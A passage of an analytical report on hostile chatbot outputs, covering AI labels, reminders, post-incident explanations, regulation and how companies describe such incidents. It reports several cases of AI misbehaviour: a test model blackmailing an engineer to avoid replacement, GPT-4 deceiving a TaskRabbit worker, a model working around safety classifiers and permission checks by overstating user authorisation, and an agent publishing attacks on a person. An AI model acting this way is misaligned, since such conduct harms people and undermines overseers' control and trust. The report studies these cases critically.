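A notice can also include more than "this is an AI". *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Bradford and Garg, 2023) tested whether explaining how a chatbot was trained changes how people see it. The researchers showed 914 Americans three video clips of text conversations between a user called Casey and a chatbot called Neo. They adapted the chats from real ones with companion apps and chose moments likely to provoke a reaction. In one, Neo tells Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you."

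Some participants first read that Neo had learned the patterns of human language from a huge amount of text and that it remembered what users told it. Others learned only that Neo was a chatbot or an "AI friend". A fifth group thought Neo was a person.

| What participants had read | Creepiness, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Neo is a person | 2.65 |
| Neo is an AI, with no explanation (two groups) | 2.63 and 2.63 |
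| Neo is an AI, with an explanation (two groups) | 2.46 and 2.56 |

Explaining that Neo was an AI barely changed how creepy it seemed, lowering the score by about 0.12 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. It also made Neo seem slightly more likeable and socially skilled. All three effects were only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested four outcomes, so a replication would be useful.

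Part of the creepiness score measured implied malice, with questions about whether Neo had bad intentions or was watching Casey. The explanation slightly reduced this part of the score too. But it also stated that Neo did not collect users' phone locations or data from their social media accounts, which by itself would make readers less inclined to think that Neo was watching Casey. The study cannot separate this effect from the effect of learning about language models.

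The explanation did not change how strongly people believed that Neo had opinions or that it talked to Casey because it wanted to. This fits the prediction fairly well, since people learned how the chatbot worked and still attributed about as much of a mind to it. However, they were watching someone else's odd conversation and were not insulted themselves. More than half said they worked in computing or AI, so they may also have had less to learn from the explanation than most users would.

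The content of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by van Straten and others in which eight- and nine-year-olds learned that a robot lacked human psychological abilities. The children then anthropomorphised it less but also liked it less. An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have made companies add a similar statement, that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The law in force only requires companies to say that the companion is not human.

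Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the omitted sentence might have done more to soften an insult, by weakening the belief that AI can feel. It might also have left some users less comforted.

### Labels on persuasive and supportive messages

Labels saying that an AI wrote a message seem to do little to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

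Labels affect how people experience supportive messages. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones. But people felt less heard by the same words when they learned that an AI had written them.

Raveendhran and Foulk found a benefit from the same kind of label. In their first experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about how this felt, then all heard the same supportive recording. Some were told it came from a coworker, and others that it came from an AI system.

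| Rating after the support, from 1 to 5 | "AI" | "Coworker" |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged by the supporter | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Negative emotions | 2.80 | 3.06 |
| Anxiety | 3.19 | 3.73 |
| Stress | 2.97 | 3.39 |

A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline, and people again felt less fear of being judged by the AI (2.80) than by the coworker (3.21) or the stranger (3.12). The AI also produced less fear in a third experiment, in which people discussed real experiences with a real person or a real AI. The researchers think this happens because people do not expect an AI to care enough to judge them. In a pilot study, people rated humans' tendency to judge others negatively at 6.2 out of 7, and AI's at 3.8.

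These effects are fairly large for a label, so the simplest version of the prediction is wrong. People's beliefs about a source can change how they feel even when its words stay the same. But the label reduced the fear of judgement without removing it. The average was 3.00, the middle of the scale, although some of that fear may have been left over from the supervisor's rudeness.

People who think an AI does not really judge them may find its insults easier to dismiss, which would fit the weaker anger in Ludlage's "chatbot" group. But someone who confides in a chatbot because it seems unable to judge them may be especially shaken when it calls them worthless. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only supportive replies to minor troubles, and measured feelings immediately afterwards, so their results do not show which reaction to hostility is more likely.

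The persuasion results suggest another limit to labels. An insult expresses contempt and makes a claim, such as that the reader is a burden on society. A label may weaken the contempt, because a machine seems to have none, but leave the claim just as convincing. For a reader who already suspects that they are a burden, the claim may be the worse part. This extrapolates from arguments about public policy, which people may judge quite differently from remarks about themselves.

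### Reminders for isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argue that repeated reminders could do harm. Most people who choose a companion chatbot already know it is not human, and some confide in it for that reason. Reminding an isolated person that their main source of support is not a person and never can be could leave them feeling lonelier. The researchers worry that in the worst cases this distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

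In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, people feared judgement less from an AI, which supports one step in this argument. The rest is plausible but largely untested. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw their reasons for caution from earlier research rather than from an experiment that gave reminders to only some users. Bores's hope that interruptions will prevent unhealthy attachment is just as untested. Companies could settle much of this by randomly varying the interval between reminders, where the law allows it, and measuring users' loneliness over several months.

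Reminders could be particularly badly timed when they follow a hostile message. If a companion chatbot has just called an isolated user pathetic, a banner saying that it is not human might help the user dismiss the remark, but it might also hurt them further by reminding them that they have nobody else to talk to.

### Before, during or after

A notice at the start of a conversation, a regular reminder and an explanation after a hostile message do different jobs.

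| | Notice at the start | Regular reminders | Explanation after a hostile message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | That it is an AI | The same thing again | What went wrong and whether anything can follow |
| Who it could help | Anyone who would otherwise think a person was typing | People who have begun to treat the chatbot as a person | Someone who is frightened now |
| Main weakness | Easy to ignore or forget | Rarely arrives when it is needed | Someone or something has to notice the message |

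People may stop noticing a notice that appears every day. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises companies to adapt notices to the setting. When reminders appear every three hours, most conversations end before the first one. Even in a very long session, a hostile message sent at a random moment would come an average of an hour and a half before the next reminder.

An explanation shown right after a threatening message would reach the user while they were still upset and could give them the facts a frightened person needs. For a chatbot like Gemini, the company might write that software produced the message, that no employee wrote or approved it, and that the chatbot cannot contact anyone or act outside the conversation. It should include only the statements that are true. If the message mentioned suicide, the notice should also offer a crisis line, even if the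 user has expressed no suicidal thoughts. The user should be able to save the conversation and report it.

The explanation should come from the company, in a notice outside the chat window, rather than from the chatbot. If a user asks a chatbot why it wrote something cruel, it will probably apologize in the first person, which strengthens the impression that someone was speaking, and it may also invent a motive.

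Xu and colleagues warn that explanations of particular outputs are hard to generate and can do harm when they are wrong. A company often won't know within seconds why its model produced an insult, and it should say so: "We do not yet know why this happened, but no person sent it." This is less satisfying than a technical explanation, but users more urgently need to know whether a person sent the message.

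The main obstacle to showing users an explanation after a hostile reply is detecting such replies automatically. Suppose one reply in a million is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Out of a billion replies, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so more than 99% of the explanations would follow harmless replies. If a filter were reliable enough to trigger explanations, the company could use it to block hostile replies before anyone read them.

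It would be better to let the user trigger the explanation, by pressing a button or objecting in the chat. Under the EU's rules, the Commission already expects a chatbot to disclose what it is whenever a user asks or seems confused about whether a person is involved. Someone who responds to an insult by asking who is writing should therefore get an answer immediately.

Apparently nobody has compared the three approaches after a hostile message. The best evidence against relying on explanations is still that one failed to reassure Sumedha Reddy, but she is one person, and other people gave her the explanation, possibly well after the event. An experiment could show consenting healthy adults a harsh message from a chatbot, randomly assign each to one type of notice or none, and ask how hurt they felt right afterwards and a day later. It would need about 400 people per group to have a good chance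 of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and around 1,600 per group for an effect as small as the one Xu and colleagues found.

### Making chatbots less human-like

Another approach is to remove the cues that suggest a mind. New York will soon require companion chatbots to drop some of these cues with children. From 1 January 2027, they may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are a real person with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law also bars designs that encourage self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

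This law could apply to hostile output more directly than any notice rule. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill covers outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions or as emotional appeals. A companion that told a child "I think you're worthless" would arguably break that rule, though the law's main target is false intimacy.

But rules about wording are a weak safeguard against hostile messages. Developers already train chatbots not to abuse people, and hostile messages appear when that training fails. A chatbot that breaks a rule against cruelty may well break a rule against opinions too. Gemini's message also didn't use the word "I", so banning that word would not have affected it, and a tutor can hardly avoid addressing a student as "you".

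Companies have more control over the interface, which stays the same whatever the model writes. They can leave out a human name, a face, a realistic voice, the moving dots that suggest someone is typing, and the human typing speed that helped Ludlage pass a chatbot off as a person. There is no direct evidence that removing these features makes an insult hurt less, but removing them is inexpensive and does not require detecting the insult.

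Telling users that they are talking to a machine may still make companion apps less comforting, since Replika users who saw the app as more human reported more benefit. Overly broad rules could also make ordinary conversation awkward. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A plain design takes less away from a homework assistant or search engine than from a companion, so it makes sense to start with those products.

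### When "it is only a machine" is false reassurance

All these measures assume that recipients would be safer, or at least no worse off, if they thought of the source as a machine, which is wrong when the machine can act or a person is using it. Knowing that an agent had attacked him spared Shambaugh the fear of a violent stranger, but it did not protect him from what the agent had published or might publish next. He needed to know who was running it and how to make them stop, but the operator stayed silent for six days.

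The European Commission's guidelines now say that agents, including coding agents, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a company cannot predict whether an agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

The rule applied too late for Shambaugh and might not have helped him anyway. It places the duty on an agent's provider, not on a hobbyist who uses the agent. A provider can make an agent display its operator's name, but the operator can enter a false one. The Act's transparency rules cover free and open-source AI systems but not the components that people build into them, and it is unclear whether software like OpenClaw is a system or a component. A blog post attacking someone may also not count as a direct interaction with that person.

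A verified identity would be more useful than a name the agent supplies. The Commission suggests that agents could carry electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets. Websites that let agents post could require them. The sites would not have to publish the operator's name, because publishing it might expose a careless hobbyist to the same sort of harassment. They would only need to know who the operator is, forward complaints, suspend the agent if the operator does not respond, and give the name to a court if asked.

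A person attacked by an agent may have no account with the company that made the agent, so the company may be unable to notify them. The site that hosts the attack is better placed to do so. A useful notice would cover who operates the agent, whether it is still running, what else it can reach, and how to have false claims removed.

When a person uses AI to threaten someone, a label is even less help. According to the Commission, the AI Act's labelling duty does not apply to people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity and share them on social media. The company that makes the image generator must still add a machine-readable mark, so someone in Caitlin Roper's position might be able to confirm that a picture of her was fake. But she would not learn from the mark who made the picture, how much they knew about where she lived, or whether they meant to go there.

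A notice should therefore state whether a machine produced the message and, separately, whether anyone or anything could act on it. Current chatbot laws mostly require the first disclosure, but a frightened recipient often already knows that a machine produced the message and is more worried about whether the threat could be carried out.

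## How developers describe hostile outputs to the public

Most people who hear about a hostile output learn of it from a company's statement, a press release or a news story. These accounts can mislead readers by describing the message only as a malfunction, without saying how it affected the recipient, or by attributing to the machine a motive that nobody has shown it to have.

### "Non-sensical"

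In a statement quoted by CBS News, Google described the Gemini message as an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give. The company admitted that the message violated its policies and said it had acted to prevent similar outputs.

Calling the message "non-sensical" could mean that nobody intended it, which is probably true, or that it had no meaning, which is false. The Reddys objected that the message was more serious than the word suggested.

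The most useful part of the statement is where Google admits that the message broke its policies, and so accepts that the output was unacceptable whatever produced it. The rest tells readers little. Google calls the message "non-sensical" without explaining its cause. It says such responses happen "sometimes", but this covers every kind of nonsense, so readers cannot tell whether Google had found one message like this or thousands. The "action" could have been anything from a filter that blocks one paragraph to retraining the model. The statement also contains no apology to Reddy, no offer of help and no crisis line for anyone else who might receive such a message, though Google may have contacted him privately.

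Google had good reasons to keep its first statement short. Reporters wanted a quick answer, the company may not have known the cause, and Reddy had raised the question of liability. But a company can publish a fuller account later.

### Revenge in a car park

Lancaster University's press release for Tantucci and Culpeper's parking experiment, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, opens by claiming that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Revenge requires a grievance and a wish to get even, but ChatGPT was responding to other people's arguments, and nobody had wronged it. "Learn" might also suggest that its hostility lasted beyond each dispute, which the researchers did not test.

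The paper itself, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, is more careful, at least at the start. Tantucci and Culpeper explain that they will sometimes write that ChatGPT "expresses impoliteness" when they mean that its text does. They say this is "not to attribute agency to the system", but to reflect how users often engage with such text. They are less guarded in the abstract, where they ask whether AI can "learn" to be verbally violent and answer, "Unfortunately, it can."

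The press release quotes the study as the first to analyse AI's ability to make people "accountable" for what they said "and/or desire a payback". The corresponding sentence in the manuscript in the university's repository refers to AI's ability to "enact forms of accountability for what interlocutors say" and does not mention desire. The press office may have quoted an earlier draft.

Some motives have better support. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (Nolan, 2025) gives a motive that the message itself supports, because the model threatened to reveal the affair if its replacement went ahead. The headline does not mention that the engineer and the affair were invented, but the summary below it does, and further down Fortune (2025) calls the test "fictional and highly contrived".

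*AnthroScore* (2024) found that news headlines tend to describe technology such as AI in more human terms than research paper abstracts do. The difference remained when the comparison included only papers that news articles had cited, so reporters' choice of papers does not fully explain it.

Companies also use human terms when they market chatbots as "assistants" and "agents", as Brookings points out. Google wrote on its blog in 2023 that Gemini could "understand, explain and generate high-quality code", according to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). A company that describes its chatbot's successes as understanding and its failures as nonsense gives the public no consistent idea of what the chatbot is.

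### The dispute over mental-state language

Researchers disagree about whether to describe AI systems in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such anecdotes convinced many people that apes could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

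Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on scheming could make similar mistakes, including relying on striking anecdotes and leaving out control conditions. They also object to its language. One paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times, and Anthropic's blackmail study describes models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They argue that a model can play many roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown any wish to hurt people.

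Repeating a study with a mundane story is one suggested way to check whether its result is alarming only because of the original story. For example, researchers sometimes tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and report that it resists shutdown. They could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If it wavered as much between the desserts, the wavering in the shutdown test would be weak evidence of a wish to survive.

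Defenders of mental-state language reply that the comparison with an actor supports them, because if a model is playing an assistant that has goals, it is accurate to say that the assistant has goals, and the assistant is what users deal with. They add that avoiding such language would make papers much harder for the public to understand without making them more scientific. Some argue that deception cannot be defined without referring to what the deceiver believes.

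The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms are often hard to avoid and can be reasonable, but they ask researchers to use such terms only where the evidence supports them.

When describing hostile outputs, it helps to separate words for what a message does from words for the motive or intent behind it. "Blackmail" describes a demand backed by a threat to reveal a secret, and anyone can find both in the transcript. Readers can check "threat" and "insult" the same way. Calling blackmail an "undesirable output" would be less accurate and would not warn readers what the message could do to the engineer. "Revenge", "malice" and "willing" need evidence that a transcript alone rarely provides.

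Words such as "deceive" and "blackmail" can imply more than an act. Summerfield and colleagues note that a deceiver must have an accurate picture of the truth as well as give someone false information. Many people would say that a blackmailer must intend to gain something. A report that uses such a word for a machine should therefore define it, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* does with its rule for identifying blackmail.

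### What system cards disclose

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes blackmail unusually frankly. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when the replacement did not seem to share them.

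Right after that figure, the card also discloses that the researchers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Without that information, a reader could easily mistake the 84% for a measure of how Claude usually behaves.

Such details often get lost when people repeat a result. Summerfield and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and posing as a blind person to get help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

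Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers real use as well as tests. While monitoring its internal use, the company found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some even rarer violations occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The company found no "overtly malicious actions" in this monitoring.

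According to the card, the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and was not "pursuing any independent goal". This explanation is also a claim about motive, and it needs as much evidence as a claim of "revenge" does. Readers may examine it less closely because it is reassuring.

The executive summary gives no separate rate for insults or threats to users. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer to covering everyday unpleasantness, reporting that the model gave less flattery than its predecessor but did not improve on "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging. A company that can track discouraging replies can presumably track insults too.

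Scott Shambaugh, the target of one hostile output, gave the fullest public account of any case described here. He could publish the agent's personality file because the agent's operator came forward. Reddy had only the conversation, and Google held all the other information about how the output was produced.

### Whether wording changes fear or blame

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that it shifts blame from companies to their products. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. If people talk about the car's poor judgement, they may overlook the developers and operators. Experiments give this worry only limited support.

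In the study of agentive framing, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version of the story made the AI the subject of the key sentences, and the other described it as a tool. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. The average ratings were 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients.

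Average ratings did not differ between the two versions. In a more detailed analysis, students held the company slightly less responsible when the AI was the subject, and those with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible. Both results were only just statistically significant. Experience of AI did not protect students from both effects, since more experienced students showed a larger drop in how responsible they held the company.

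*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 718 Americans read neutral articles about AI in either anthropomorphic or plainer language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to these rankings, or to most other opinions about AI.

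Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society clearly more negatively, but held users and developers about as responsible as before. A text's claims about AI may therefore affect readers more than verbs that make AI sound human. But the study tested only a single reading of general articles, and years of headlines about scheming machines could have a larger effect.

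The way researchers ask about blame also affects their results. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises a study by Joo in which people who saw AI as human-like blamed it more. When they rated each party separately, they did not blame the company less. They did when they had to divide the blame between the parties, a method in which any extra blame for the AI has to come from someone else's share.

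None of these studies measured how much reports of hostile outputs frightened people. Researchers could measure this by describing the Gemini message to different readers as nonsense, as a request to die or as an act of malice. The effect of words like "revenge" on readers is still uncertain, so for now the best reason to avoid them is that they are unsupported.

### What a useful report would contain

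A useful public report would include the full exchange, the cause if known, how often such outputs occur, whether the system could act on its words, the effect on the recipient, and the fix. The table applies this list to Google's statement and to Anthropic's account of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.

| | Google on the Gemini message | Anthropic on blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Not included | Summary of the scenario |
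| Cause | A general type of error | Conditions that produced the behaviour, but not its origin in training |
| Rate | "Sometimes", for all nonsense | 84% of runs in one version of the test |
| Ability to act | Not mentioned | A fictional company, so no real threat |
| Effect on recipient | Not mentioned | No real recipient |
| Fix | Unspecified action | None given alongside the result |

Anthropic had an easier task than Google, because it was describing a test it had designed and could repeat, while Google was answering for an accident that had frightened a real person.

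Publishing the exchange lets readers correct mistakes in other accounts of it. Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* wrongly describes Vidhay Reddy as a woman and attributes to him his sister's remark about throwing out her devices. But it links to the full conversation, where readers can look for signs that he provoked the reply. A company should ask the recipient's permission before publishing and remove private details. It should also put abusive text behind a warning, since some readers may be at risk of self-harm.

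To look for the cause, Google could have rerun the conversation many times on the same version of Gemini. If 500 out of 100,000 runs had produced abuse, something in the conversation probably made abuse more likely. If none had, the chance of abuse in each run would probably be below about one in 33,000, and the original message would look more like a rare accident or a fault elsewhere in the system. Outsiders could not run this test reliably because they did not control the version or its settings.

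The same method can test a fix, as long as the company also varies the conversation. Otherwise, a filter that blocks only the original wording would pass.

A company that does not know what caused a hostile output should say so and publish an update when it learns more, as Anthropic eventually did for the blackmail.

The section on the recipient should report what the person experienced, if they agree, and what help the company offered.

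A company can describe a hostile output accurately without deciding whether its model can mean anything. Google called Gemini's response "non-sensical", but it could have written that Gemini told a student to die while he was asking about the problems of ageing, and that he had not asked for abuse. That description would be about as short, and readers would understand why he was frightened.
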